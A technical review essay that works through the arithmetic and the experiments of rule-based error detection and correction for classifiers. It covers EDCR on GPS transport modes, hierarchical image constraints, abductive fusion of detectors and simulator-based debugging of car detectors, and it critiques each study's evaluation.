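The effect of an error rule on one class follows from counting. Suppose the classifier gives the label "train" to N tracks, with precision P and recall R. Then PN of the labels are right. The rule applies to sN of them, where the support s counts only tracks with this label. With a confidence of c, the rule deletes csN wrong labels and (1 − c)sN right ones. That leaves (1 − s)N labels, of which PN − (1 − c)sN are right, so

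new precision = (P − (1 − c)s) / (1 − s).

Subtracting P and simplifying gives

rise in precision = s(c − (1 − P)) / (1 − s).

For recall, we need the number of true trains. The classifier found PN of them, which is a share R of the total, so the total is PN/R. Deleting (1 − c)sN right labels therefore lowers recall by

(1 − c)sN ÷ (PN/R) = (1 − c)sR/P.

For 1,000 predictions with P = 0.80, R = 0.90, s = 0.10 and c = 0.70, the rule applies to 100 labels, 70 of them wrong and 30 right.

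| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks labelled "train" | 1,000 | 900 |
| Right | 800 | 770 |
| Wrong | 200 | 130 |
| True trains, whatever their label | 889 | 889 |
| Precision | 0.800 | 0.856 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.866 |

Precision rises only if c is greater than 1 − P, the label's existing error rate. Here that threshold is 20%, so even a fairly poor rule raises precision. With a confidence of 30%, the same 100 deletions would raise precision to 0.811, but recall would fall to 0.821. A rule that deleted labels at random would have a confidence of about 20%, so it would lower recall and leave precision unchanged.

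*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, by Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, derives the same results in terms of probabilities and shows that they don't require any events to be independent. But the formulas are exact only for the data that supplied P, R, s and c, and all four can change in a new city. If 40% of the "train" labels there are wrong and the rule's confidence is still 30%, the rule deletes labels that are correct more often than average, and precision falls. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian expect the error rate to be higher on unfamiliar data, where EDCR is supposed to help, so a rule needs a higher confidence there.

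### How the learner chooses conditions

The user sets ε, the largest acceptable loss of recall for a class. The recall formula implies that the rule may delete at most εPN/R correct labels. In the example, this limit is 44 when ε = 0.05.

The learner starts with an empty rule. At each step, it adds the condition that lets the rule catch the most errors while staying within the limit. It stops when adding any remaining condition would exceed the limit.

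This method is greedy because it never reconsiders a condition it has added. Xi and colleagues justify it by proving that the number of errors caught is submodular, which means that adding a condition to a rule never catches more new errors than adding it to a shorter version of that rule, since each error counts only once. Greedy methods have a performance guarantee for problems of this kind, but it is weak here. In the 2023 version, it is only 1/|C| of the best possible result, where |C| is the number of available conditions, so with ten conditions it is a tenth.

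The greedy method is hardly necessary here because there are so few conditions. Five classes give five conditions based on other networks and up to five speed limits. Ten conditions have 1,024 subsets, and a computer could quickly test them all for every class. The greedy method would matter if there were hundreds of conditions. Its running time grows with the square of the number of conditions and in proportion to the number of tracks.

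A more practical problem is that the learner maximises the number of errors caught rather than precision. Xi and colleagues show that cs, the share of labels that the rule rightly deletes, is an upper limit on the rise in precision as long as s is no greater than 1 − P. In the example, cs is 0.07 and the actual rise is 0.056. Maximising cs does not always maximise precision. Suppose that the rule in the example already catches 70 errors and deletes 30 right labels, and that one more condition would catch 1 new error and delete another 14 right labels. The total of 44 right labels deleted is within the allowed limit, so the learner adds the condition. Precision drops from 0.856 to 0.854 and recall from 0.866 to 0.851. Checking that each new condition raises precision would prevent this.

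The problem may have been rare in practice. When Xi and colleagues varied ε on test data that resembled the training data, precision rose with ε. Recall never fell by more than ε, and it often fell by much less than the formula predicted. The value of ε that gave the best F1 differed between classes. They suggest setting ε separately for each class, low where missing true members is harmful and high where false labels are, but they have not tested this.

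### Networks and speed limits as conditions

The first source of conditions is a set of additional binary networks. For each of the five classes, Xi and colleagues trained a network to separate that class from the others, such as "drive" from "non-drive". The corresponding condition is true if the network assigns the track to that class. Each network was trained on examples from all five classes, so it is not a one-class classifier in the strict sense, which learns only from members of one class.

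An appendix to the 2023 version suggests using older classifiers in the same way. Engineers usually discard an old model when a better one appears, but they could keep it to check the new one. The appendix recommends a threshold of 0.9 for the old model, instead of the usual 0.5, so that only a high score from the old model overrides the new one.

The second source is speed. Xi and colleagues scaled all speeds so that the fastest track recorded while driving had a value of 1, which gave the fastest track recorded on a train a value of 0.751. They treat any track above 0.751 as a drive. A track at 0.73 is too fast for walking, cycling or the bus, so it must be a drive or a train trip, and they use the classifier's scores for those two classes to choose between them.

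The training data cannot show how reliable such a limit is, because the limit is the maximum for trains in that same data. The rule "predicted train and faster than 0.751" therefore has a confidence of 100% there, provided that it applies to at least one track. A single record sets the limit, and if that record contains a GPS error, the limit is wrong for every track. The limit would also fail in a country with faster trains.

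Shakarian, Simari and Bastian call a condition "distribution invariant" if it continues to indicate errors across a given set of environments. Their examples are contradictory labels and the configuration of a sensor. Labelling a car both "Toyota" and "American" indicates an error in any environment, whereas a speed limit taken from one collection of GPS tracks may not hold in another city.

### Why correction is harder than detection

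A rule that deletes labels only needs to pick out a group of tracks with more errors than usual to be useful, but a rule that replaces labels must also select the correct one from four alternatives.

Suppose an error rule flags 100 tracks labelled "train", of which 30 really are trains. The other 70 are 25 drives, 25 bus journeys, 10 bike rides and 10 walks, so the rule's confidence is 70%. Deleting the 100 labels will raise precision as long as more than 30% of all "train" labels are right. But replacing them with the best single alternative, "drive" or "bus", would reduce the number of correct labels from 30 to 25. With only two classes, all 70 errors would belong to the other class, and relabelling would correct 70 labels and make 30 correct ones wrong.

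Shakarian, Simari and Bastian explain this by noting that a well-trained classifier already gives each track the most probable label. If it cannot tell the tracks in some group apart, the second most probable label will be right even less often than the first. A correction rule can improve on the classifier's labels only if its condition contains information that the classifier lacks or does not use.

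They also prove a limit on relabelling. Take tracks that the classifier labelled α and that satisfy a condition c, and suppose that a rule changes their label to β. If

P(β is true | predicted α, and c) ≤ P(β is true | predicted β),

the precision of β cannot rise, and it falls if the left side is strictly smaller. The reason is the same as for any average. If 80% of the existing "drive" labels are right and only 60% of the new ones are, the combined share must lie below 80%. With 500 existing labels and 100 new ones, precision falls from 80% to 77%.

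The theorem concerns the precision of one class, not overall accuracy. Suppose that those 100 tracks had the label "train" and consisted of 60 drives, 30 trains and 10 others. Relabelling them as drives would lower the precision of "drive" but double the number of correct labels in the group from 30 to 60. Most users would prefer the new labels, but the EDCR learner rejects the change because it removes every pair of condition and label whose confidence is no higher than the existing precision of the target class.

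The learner can also reject relabellings that improve both precision and recall. Xi and colleagues state that precision and recall increase if and only if the confidence of the correction rule increases. This holds if the rule always applies to the same number of tracks, but it can fail when the learner adds another pair to the rule. For example, suppose a class has 100 predictions, 50 of them correct. A pair that moves 10 tracks into the class, 9 of them correctly, raises precision to 53.6%. A second pair that moves in 10 more, 6 of them correctly, raises precision to 54.2% and also raises recall, because the class gains six more true members. But the second pair lowers the rule's confidence from 90% to 75%, so the learner, which optimises confidence, would leave it out.

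A correction rule that simply moved tracks into one class would take some true members away from other classes. To limit this loss, EDCR learns the error rules first and builds the correction rules only from conditions and labels that those rules selected. A track can get a new label only after it has lost its old one, so relabelling doesn't reduce recall in the other classes any further than the detection step did.

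### The GeoLife tests

Xi and colleagues tested EDCR on the records of 69 people in GeoLife, a collection of GPS tracks. They cut the tracks into sequences of 40 points and calculated speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and how sharply the person turned. They then trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) from 2018, the Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Network (LRCN) from 2022, which they describe as the best earlier method, and LRCNa, their own extension of LRCN.

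The way Xi and colleagues divided the data affected accuracy far more than the rules did. Earlier studies had assigned segments to the training and test sets at random, so parts of the same journey could end up in both. LRCN was 95.2% accurate with that kind of split. When Xi and colleagues removed the overlap and kept the records in order, its accuracy was 74.7%. The older CNN did slightly better on this strict split, at 75.5%.

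The main results come from the strict split. In the table, error precision is the share of flagged tracks that the network misclassified, and error recall is the share of all misclassified tracks that the rules flagged. Error F1 combines the two.

| Network | Error precision | Error recall | Error F1 | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
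| LRCN | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| CNN | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 |

The gains in accuracy are small. With the rules, LRCN classifies 13 more trajectories correctly per 1,000. The best accuracy with rules, 0.763, is only 0.8 percentage points above that of the CNN without rules. Xi and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs of the same network, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small would recur.

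They repeated the comparison under six ways of splitting the data. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 18 resulting comparisons and stayed the same in the other 6. This is encouraging, but it depends on how they chose ε, which the paper does not explain. Someone who tries several values and keeps the one with the best test accuracy will rarely report a loss, because they can nearly always choose a rule set that changes nothing.

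The 2023 version also reports macro F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare and common classes count equally. On the strict split, macro F1 rose from 0.734 to 0.751 for LRCNa but only from 0.738 to 0.741 for LRCN. LRCN's gain in accuracy therefore probably came mostly from the common classes.

Some of the gain may come from combining networks rather than from the rules. The corrected system contains the original network and five binary ones, and several networks together often classify better than one. The experiments don't include a simple combination of the networks, such as letting a binary network overrule the main one whenever its score is higher, so it is unclear how much the rule learner adds to the extra networks.

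### Near-perfect detection, little accuracy

The two halves of the table are hard to reconcile. Out of 1,000 test tracks, the CNN misclassifies 245. If the detection scores also describe the test set, the rules flag 241 of these errors and only about 3 correctly classified tracks, yet accuracy doesn't improve.

Part of the explanation is that detecting an error removes the wrong label without supplying the correct one. If "unknown" counts as a wrong answer, even perfect detection doesn't raise accuracy, so any improvement has to come from the correction rules, which have the difficulties described above.

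This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because with such good detection, even replacing each flagged label with one of the other four at random would help. When the network's label is wrong, the random replacement would be right a quarter of the time. For the CNN, this would correct about 60 tracks and mislabel 3 that were correct, raising accuracy from 0.755 to about 0.81. For LRCN, accuracy would rise from 0.747 to about 0.795, while the correction rules raised it to 0.760.

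If the rules had removed 241 of the CNN's 245 errors on the test set, 99.5% of the remaining labels would have been right, even without any relabelling. A classifier that leaves a quarter of the tracks unlabelled and is almost never wrong about the rest would be a far more valuable result than a gain of one percentage point, but Xi and colleagues do not claim this result.

In the 2025 version, Xi and colleagues state that the error rules for the detection test came from the same training data as the network. They do not state which tracks they used to calculate error precision, recall and F1, and they name the test set only for the accuracy figures.

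They most likely scored detection on the training data, or on other tracks for which the conditions were unusually reliable. Both kinds of condition look better on training data than they are. The binary networks learned the labels of those tracks, so when one of them contradicts the main network there, it will often be right. The speed limits cannot produce a false alarm on the training data. Networks of similar design, trained on the same tracks as the main one, would be unlikely to pick out 98% of its errors on new tracks with almost no false alarms.

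Detection could also be excellent and accuracy still barely improve, because the correction learner rejects any relabelling whose confidence is below the precision of the target class. If that precision is typically about 75%, the learner rejects a relabelling that is right 50% of the time, even when nearly all the original labels are wrong and the change would help a great deal. In that case, the published method misses a large gain that would be easy to obtain. Xi and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could find out by calculating the detection scores on the test set. Until somebody does, the F1 of up to 0.984 should not be read as an estimate of how well the rules find errors on new tracks.

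### Two classes missing from the training data

Xi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar kinds of transport by training the three networks without walks or drives and then testing them on all five classes. When they learned the rules from the same reduced training data, accuracy improved by 6.41% for LRCNa, 8.51% for LRCN and 7.76% for the CNN. They attribute these gains to error detection.

The percentages elsewhere in the paper are relative. A gain of 1.7%, for example, is a rise from 0.747 to 0.760. If the improvements here are also relative, they amount to 3.5 to 5 percentage points.

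It is unclear how detection could raise accuracy in this test. The rules were learned without any examples of walking, so they could not correct a label to "walk", and deleting a wrong label does not supply the right one. The paper does not specify how the score treats "unknown". It may count "unknown" as the right answer for a track from a missing class, which would suit the purpose, since users want a warning for a scooter or a boat. But then the comparison favours the system with rules, because the original network cannot answer "unknown" and so gets every walk and every drive wrong. Alternatively, the correction rules may have moved tracks between the three familiar classes, in which case the gain isn't evidence about how the rules handle unfamiliar transport.

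Xi and colleagues then added some labelled walks and drives to the data used to learn the rules, without changing the networks. Adding 20% of these samples raised accuracy to 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17–18%. This result is the paper's best argument for EDCR, because someone who uses a classifier through an online service, without access to its weights, could adapt it to new classes in the same way.

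The experiment does not compare the rules with retraining the network on the same samples, the obvious alternative for someone with access to the network. It is also unclear whether the system at this stage included binary networks for walking and driving. If it did, those networks could have recognised the new classes by themselves, and the rules would have done little more than copy their outputs.

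Walks and drives may also be poor stand-ins for scooters. The fastest drives exceed the speed limits of all the other classes, so a speed condition catches them easily. A scooter moves at speeds that bikes, buses and cars also reach, so no speed limit would distinguish it. The clearest sign of an unfamiliar vehicle would be a track that all the binary networks reject. The paper's rules can't express this, because each binary-network condition is true only when a network accepts the track, and the rules have no "not".

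### What a reader learns from a rule

Xi and colleagues count explainability among the advantages of EDCR over other ways of finding unusual inputs, such as one-class support vector machines. How far this is true depends on the conditions. Compare two error rules for the label "train":

- The label is wrong if the track is faster than 0.751.
- The label is wrong if the binary network for "drive" accepts the track.

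The first rule gives a reason that a person can check. Someone who knows the local railway can raise the limit, and someone who suspects a GPS error can look at the trajectory.

The second rule only records that two networks disagree. Explaining why they disagree requires explaining the binary network, which is the original problem with a different network. The rule also doesn't help with collecting data, because it doesn't show what the confusing drives have in common, which might be motorway travel or a poor signal. The only ways to edit the rule are to delete it or change the network's threshold.

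Such a rule is still useful because an engineer can use its confidence to decide how much weight to give the disagreement for each label. For example, the "drive" network might be right in 90% of the cases where it contradicts the label "train" but in only 40% of those where it contradicts "bus". But this is a measurement of two networks, and a plain table of their disagreements would contain the same information.

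The paper doesn't print any of the learned rules or report how many errors the speed limits and the binary networks each caught. I expect the networks caught most of them, since a speed limit applies only when a track is faster than every training example of a class. Xi and colleagues leave human checks of the rules behind corrected labels to future work. Other EDCR studies also use models as conditions. According to Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, one on images combines them with a hierarchy of class labels, and one on time series uses only models.

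More informative conditions seem possible for GPS tracks. The platform that Xi and colleagues built for HAYSTAC already stores map data in a knowledge graph, a database of places and the relations between them, which it uses to generate realistic movement. A program could use the same data to calculate whether a track runs along a railway line or stops at bus stops. A person could understand the rule "predicted train and far from any railway", and it would probably transfer to another city better than a speed limit.

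## Rules used as constraints and to combine classifiers

When a classifier gives each input two related labels, contradictions between them can provide another source of conditions. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) extended EDCR to image classifiers that output a fine label, such as "T-14", and a coarse one, such as "tank". If a network labels a photograph "T-14" and "self-propelled artillery", at least one label is wrong, because a T-14 is a tank.

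### An error rule that doubles as a constraint

The Toyota rule from *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* flags the label "Toyota" if the network also outputs "American":

error_Toyota(x) ← pred_Toyota(x) ∧ pred_American(x).

As a constraint, the same rule means that no car is both a Toyota and American. An error rule can hold even when the matching constraint is false, because it describes the network's outputs rather than the cars themselves. For example, if a network often mistakes Ford pickups for Toyota pickups, "predicted Toyota and predicted pickup" might indicate an error with 80% confidence. The matching constraint, that no Toyota is a pickup, would be false.

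Kricheli and colleagues make constraints only from rules that link a fine label to a coarse one. Each of their fine labels belongs to a single coarse label, so nearly every pair the learner could pick is impossible.

Unlike the learner for GPS tracks, which had a limit on lost recall, their learner, Focused EDR, maximises the F1 of error detection, which is

2 × errors flagged ÷ (all predictions flagged + all errors).

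It adds conditions one at a time, always choosing the one that flags the fewest extra predictions per extra error caught, and then keeps only the conditions added up to the point where F1 was highest.

This objective can favour a false constraint when a network makes many errors. Suppose 50 of 100 "T-14" predictions are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones are paired with a coarse prediction other than "tank". The true constraint flags those 10, for an F1 of 0.33. Adding the condition "predicted tank" makes the rule flag all 100 predictions and raises F1 to 0.67, but the new constraint implies that a T-14 is not a tank. The risk is smaller if other conditions already catch most of the errors, or if the network makes few errors on the training data used to learn the rules.

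### How many errors the constraints can catch

Kricheli and colleagues tested the method on 9,444 photographs of military vehicles and on subsets of ImageNet (50 classes) and OpenImages, another large photograph collection (36 classes). The conditions included the network's other label, the outputs of a second, weaker model, and the outputs of binary networks for single classes. The method's F1 for detecting errors was 83.2% on the military vehicles, 77.8% on ImageNet and 65.8% on OpenImages. On the same datasets, a neural network trained to predict errors directly reached 80.2%, 69.0% and 63.7%, and the older EDCR learner reached 82.6%, 72.8% and 46.5%.

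The OpenImages score is less impressive given that flagging every test image as an error would give an F1 of at least 59%, because the classifier gets the fine label wrong in 42% of them.

Contradictory labels account for only a small part of these scores. In the military test set, the two labels contradicted each other in 126 of 1,621 images, while the fine label was wrong in about 740. Even perfect constraints could therefore flag no more than 17% of the images with errors. The limit is 8% for ImageNet and 7% for OpenImages. Most of the detection must have come from the second model and the binary networks, as it probably did for the GPS tracks.

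### Recovering the hierarchy

Kricheli and colleagues also compared the learned constraints with the true hierarchy and report that the method recovered most of the constraints. To test its tolerance to noise, they relabelled the training images of some fine classes as other fine classes and retrained everything. Constraint recovery and error detection both declined gradually as the share of relabelled classes grew. This is a demanding test if the coarse labels stayed the same, because the training data would then include images labelled as tanks at the coarse level and as artillery pieces at the fine level.

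The learner adds a condition only if it detects additional errors, so it can recover only the constraints that the network violates on the training data. For example, it cannot learn that two labels are incompatible if the network never outputs them together.

Kricheli and colleagues' method does not need an expert to supply the hierarchy, but there is a much simpler way to find it from the training labels. Every training image carries both labels, so a table of the pairs that occur together contains the hierarchy. Ignoring pairs that occur only a few times would probably deal with moderate noise too. *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (2020) learns constraints from data without using a classifier's errors, and one of its tests uses 10,000 training samples with a four-level hierarchy of labels. Kricheli and colleagues do not compare their method with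 one that learns the hierarchy directly from the labels.

### Constraints in the training loss

A Logic Tensor Network lets training use such a constraint by replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A label's degree of truth is the probability the network assigns to it. In one common version, "a and b" has the value a × b, and "not a" has the value 1 − a.

Suppose the network gives "Toyota" a probability of 0.7 and "American" a probability of 0.6. The value of "Toyota and American" is their product, 0.42, so the constraint that forbids the pair is true to degree 0.58. Training adds the 0.42, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. Lowering either probability reduces this extra penalty, but lowering "American" reduces it slightly faster, because "American" is multiplied by 0.7 and "Toyota" only by 0.6. The constraint therefore favors lowering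 the less probable label, whether or not that label is right, since only the ordinary penalty depends on the correct labels.

The table compares ordinary training with training on the learned constraints.

| Data set | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Images with contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 54.4% → 62.4% | 77.2% → 82.2% | 126 → 87 of 1,621 |
| ImageNet subset | 85.8% → 86.3% | 93.5% → 93.6% | 25 → 22 of 2,100 |
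| OpenImages subset | 57.7% → 60.1% | 90.2% → 91.2% | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

The ImageNet gains amount to 11 more correct fine labels and one more correct coarse label, which could easily be chance. The gain on military vehicles is substantial, at 131 more correct fine labels. But contradictions fell by only 39, so resolving them probably explains only part of the gain. The constraints may also have helped indirectly, by making the network use what it has learned about coarse classes when it predicts fine ones. Kricheli and colleagues do not report repeated runs or a network trained with the true hierarchy, so it is hard to say how much the learned rules contributed.

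### Choosing which models to trust

Rules learned separately for several models can contradict one another, and Shakarian, Simari and Bastian point out that the right correction is then unclear. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of abduction, the search for the best explanation of a set of observations. The observations are the labels that several object detectors give to the same objects, and an explanation is a choice of which detector to trust for which class.

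Each detector's error rules, learned from its own training data, first delete the labels that look wrong. A program then searches for the largest set of remaining labels in which the share of conflicts stays within a limit, δ. A conflict arises when one object has two labels that cannot both be true. If an object still has several labels, a tie-breaker keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

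For example, suppose a detector trained on rain and another trained on fog both find the same 100 objects and agree on 80 of them. The rain detector labels the other 20 "construction" and the fog detector labels them "vehicle". The rain detector also labels as "construction" 10 objects that the fog detector missed. Keeping every label would leave conflicts on 20 of 110 objects, or 18%. If the limit is 10%, the program has to discard either the rain detector's "construction" labels or the fog detector's "vehicle" labels. It discards the "vehicle" labels, because discarding the "construction" labels would lose the 10 extra objects. The program makes this choice based on how many objects are covered, so the labels it keeps may well be wrong for all 20 disputed objects.

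Leiva and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. The exact method is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take only whole values, here 0 or 1. The heuristic goes through the detector-class pairs one at a time. For each pair, it chooses the strictness of the error rules that adds the most labels within the budget, and never revisits a choice.

The published integer program is looser than the verbal description because it may drop a detector's label for one object and keep that detector's other labels of the same class. The 2025 formula also compares δ with the number of conflicts instead of their share, so any δ below 1 forbids conflicts. Every object then gets exactly one label, and the total is the same whichever label the program picks, so maximising the total does not help it pick the right one. If the code follows the formula, this would explain why removing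 the tie-breaker changed nothing for the exact method but reduced the heuristic's F1 by 10% to 17%. It would not explain how the exact method chooses so well.

### Six detectors in simulated weather

Leiva and colleagues trained six detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature, each in a single condition: rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves or clear weather. They then tested the detectors on 15 sets of aerial images of a simulated city, with mixed weather of varying severity.

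The exact method with the tie-breaker had the highest F1 on all 15 sets, tying with the heuristic on one. On average, its F1 was 13.6% higher than the best single detector's, rising from about 0.42 to 0.47. The gain was largest in extreme rain, where F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.57. In the worst mixed weather, F1 rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, which is too low for most uses. The best budgets were typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Leiva and colleagues seem to have found them on the test sets, which favours their method because a single detector has no budget to tune.

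Majority voting did worse than the average detector, with an average F1 of about 0.20 compared with 0.35. A follow-up with newer detectors suggests that the voting method caused the low score. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, tried several kinds of vote on the same 15 test sets. Choosing the most common label among the detectors that detected an object gave an F1 of 0.64. Stricter votes, which either require more than half of the detectors to detect the object or count a missed object as a vote, scored only 0.46. Abduction scored 0.63 with the exact method and 0.64 with the heuristic, so it had no advantage over a simple vote on ordinary images.

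The 2026 experiments also cast doubt on how much the error rules contribute. The earlier rules used hand-written conditions, such as whether a supposed pedestrian stands on the street. The new rules flag an object if the detector's internal representation of it is too far from those of typical training examples of its class. The two sets of rules produced F1 scores within 0.002 of each other, even though on one test set only 405 of the 8,673 detections flagged by either set were flagged by both. This suggests that the choice of rules hardly matters, at least on ordinary images. Deleting every label that either set flagged made the results slightly worse.

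The rules and the abduction step looked more useful when detectors were attacked. Leiva and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks three of the six detectors and makes them output the same wrong label. When the attack affected 90% of the objects, the exact method had an F1 of 0.42 and the vote had 0.35. The attack changes the label but apparently not the internal representation, which favors rules that check whether the two match. An attacker who altered the image might change both.

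All of these experiments make the task easier than it would be in real use. Before a program can find disagreements between detectors about an object, it has to establish that they detected the same one. Leiva and colleagues match detections to the true objects in the annotations, which nobody has in a new environment. In 2026 they also removed every detection that matched no true object, and they list doing this without the annotations as future work.

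### Solving time

The 2025 paper describes its solving times as practical. In the 2026 paper, which used test sets with 1,300 to 6,700 detected objects and a processor without a graphics card, the heuristic took 1.9 to 19.7 seconds per set and the exact method took 264 to 349 seconds. Leiva and colleagues report that the exact method's time per object falls to 0.005 seconds on the largest set, but this must be a mistake, because even 264 seconds spread over 6,700 objects is about 0.04 seconds each. The heuristic was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, so the exact method is worth the extra minutes only under attack.

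### Rules that overrule a classifier

In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) train a classifier and separately run FOLD-R++ on the same records to learn rules with exceptions. When the classifier and the rules disagree, the method keeps the classifier's label if its confidence score is above 0.6 and otherwise uses the rules' label. The rules describe the disease, not the classifier's errors, so they are in effect a second classifier. Overruling the first classifier helps only if the rules are right more often than it is on its low-confidence cases.

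Wielinga and Heyninck tested four kinds of classifier on five data sets of 303 to 704 records, with ten random splits into training and test data. Four data sets are medical, and the fifth concerns the location of proteins in the bacterium E. coli. Of the 20 combinations of classifier and data set, 6 improved significantly and 2 became significantly worse. The two that became worse were random forests (collections of decision trees) that were already at least 96% accurate. The support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a boundary, had the largest gains.

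| Data set | SVM alone | SVM with rules | Rules alone | Best other classifier, without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 63.5% | 71.3% | 74.3% | 80.9% |
| Autism screening | 72.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| Breast cancer | 95.2% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| E. coli | 57.1% | 87.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 91.4% | 93.1% | 62.0% | 100% |

The rules helped most where the SVM performed poorly. On heart disease and E. coli, the rules alone were more accurate than the rules and SVM combined. On all five data sets, another classifier without any rules was more accurate than either.

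The results of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training cases, did not change on any data set, probably because of the confidence threshold. With two classes and the usual default of five neighbours, the winning class always has at least three votes, so the confidence score is never below 0.6. If the code accepts predictions with a score of exactly 0.6, it never applies the rules.

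FOLD-R++ learns the rules from the training data, so no expert has to write them. Wielinga and Heyninck suggest that experts could check them, and cite a rule that agrees with medical knowledge: it diagnoses chronic kidney disease when serum creatinine (a waste product in the blood) exceeds 1.2. But the rules for this disease were only 62% accurate on their own, with an F1 of 76%, which is about what one would get by diagnosing every patient with it.

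Rules with many exceptions are also hard to follow. One heart-disease rule predicts "absent" unless one of seven exceptions applies. Wielinga and Heyninck describe a patient who met the rule's main conditions and, they write, none of its exceptions. The rule should then predict "absent", but they report that the prediction was corrected to "present". Perhaps the patient met an exception that they do not print.

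### When a rule is false

The constraint from the start of this section is false for some cars if annotators record where a car was made, because Toyota builds cars in Kentucky, and those cars are both Toyotas and American. The three methods would handle this mistake differently.

In a training loss, the false constraint conflicts with the true labels of a Kentucky-built Toyota. The usual (cross-entropy) penalty is −ln(p × q), where p and q are the probabilities of "Toyota" and "American", and the constraint adds λ × p × q. If λ is at most 1, the total is lowest when both probabilities are 1, so the constraint does no lasting harm to a network that can recognise these cars. If λ is 4, the total is lowest when p × q is 0.25, for example with both probabilities at 0.5, and the network becomes unsure of two correct labels. An engineer who later discovers the mistake has to retrain the network,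 because no single part of it contains the rule.

Abduction would count each of these cars as a conflict. The budget might let some of them keep both labels, but the tie-breaker would then remove one. Leiva and colleagues avoid this problem because their only constraint, that an object belongs to a single class, is true by definition in their task. Their learned error rules can still be wrong, but deleting a correct label does little harm if another detector supplies the same one. The method has no similar protection against errors that the detectors share, because a wrong label they all agree on causes no conflict. In a test with one detector for colour images and one for infrared, the two almost never disagreed about an object, and abduction scored 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector's 0.680.

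With a fixed order of priority, a false rule changes correct labels whenever the classifier is unsure, and no other model can override it. These errors are limited to those cases, and deleting the rule prevents them for later patients. When the classifier is confident, the threshold stops the rules from changing its label, but the explanation can still be wrong. In one breast-cancer case, the classifier correctly predicted "malignant" with a confidence score of nearly 1, while the rules gave "benign", so the system kept the correct label but attached an explanation that supported "benign".

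## Rules over simulator settings for driving scenes

A specific rule may match only a handful of images in a fixed validation set, so its fit may be due to chance. With a simulator, an engineer can test the rule by generating hundreds of new images that satisfy it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019; conference version 2020) tested rules this way in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They studied SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in road scenes and draws a box around each one. The images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a program can set the weather, time of day and position of the cars.

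### Scenes written as programs

Kim and colleagues describe their scenes in Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues presented in 2018. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. For example, the line `param time = (6*60, 18*60)` draws a time between 6:00 and 18:00, with all times equally likely. Lines that begin with "require" set conditions that every scene must meet, such as a distance of 5 to 20 metres between the camera and a car. Any feature the program leaves open takes a random value from its full range, such as one of 14 kinds of weather or one of 14 car models. As with the Super-CLEVR generator, every image comes with the exact values of its features.

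Kim and colleagues wrote four programs, each with a fixed camera. In the first, a car intrudes on a striped traffic island. In the second, one car hides another at a junction. In the third, three cars merge in front of a low sun, and in the fourth, a car cuts into the camera's lane while three others are in view.

An image counted as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8. A predicted box counted as right if it overlapped the true box enough. With one car in view, a single missed car or false box makes the image incorrect. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 6/7, or 0.86. The missed car may be the one cutting in, so the low failure rate for this scene (10.4%) leaves out some dangerous errors.

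### Learning a rule and writing it back

For each scene, Kim and colleagues generated 950 images to learn rules from and 950 to test them on. They learned rules with decision trees and with the anchors method. Decision-tree learning uses all the training images and turns each path through the tree into a rule. The anchors method starts from a single image and looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same when the other features vary. This requires many predictions, and rendering an image for each would be slow, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from the features whether the detector would succeed, and applied anchors to the forest. An anchor rule can therefore be wrong about the detector if the forest predicts the detector's success incorrectly.

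The best failure rule for the traffic island was:

x coordinate ≤ −200.76 ∧ distance ≤ 8.84 ∧ car model = PRANGER

PRANGER is the game's name for one of the 14 car models. To make the program generate only scenes that fit the rule, Kim and colleagues lowered the maximum distance from 20 metres to 8.84, restricted the car model to PRANGER and added a "require" line for the x coordinate. They generated 500 new images from each program refined this way and ran the detector on them.

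| Scene | Failures, original program | Failures, refined program | Correct, original program | Correct, best success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | 65.3% | 89.4% |
| Hidden car | 27.7% | 44.9% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| Low sun | 38.3% | 83.4% | 61.7% | 79.4% |
| Cutting in | 10.4% | 57.3% | 89.6% | 96.2% |

The failure rates in the table are more trustworthy than the success rates, which Kim and colleagues measured on the same 950 test images they had used to select the rules. They measured the failure rates on new images. They also used those new images to choose the best of four failure rules for each scene, but with 500 images per rule this adds little bias.

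Kim and colleagues obtained the four rules by using each learner with and without information from inside the network. To include this information, they divided the correct and incorrect images according to whether units in one layer matched a typical on/off pattern. This raised the precision of the anchor rule for success at the traffic island from 72.7% to 89.4%. It mostly made the failure rules worse, and two of the 16 refined programs produced slightly fewer failures than the originals.

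### Precise rules that cover few failures

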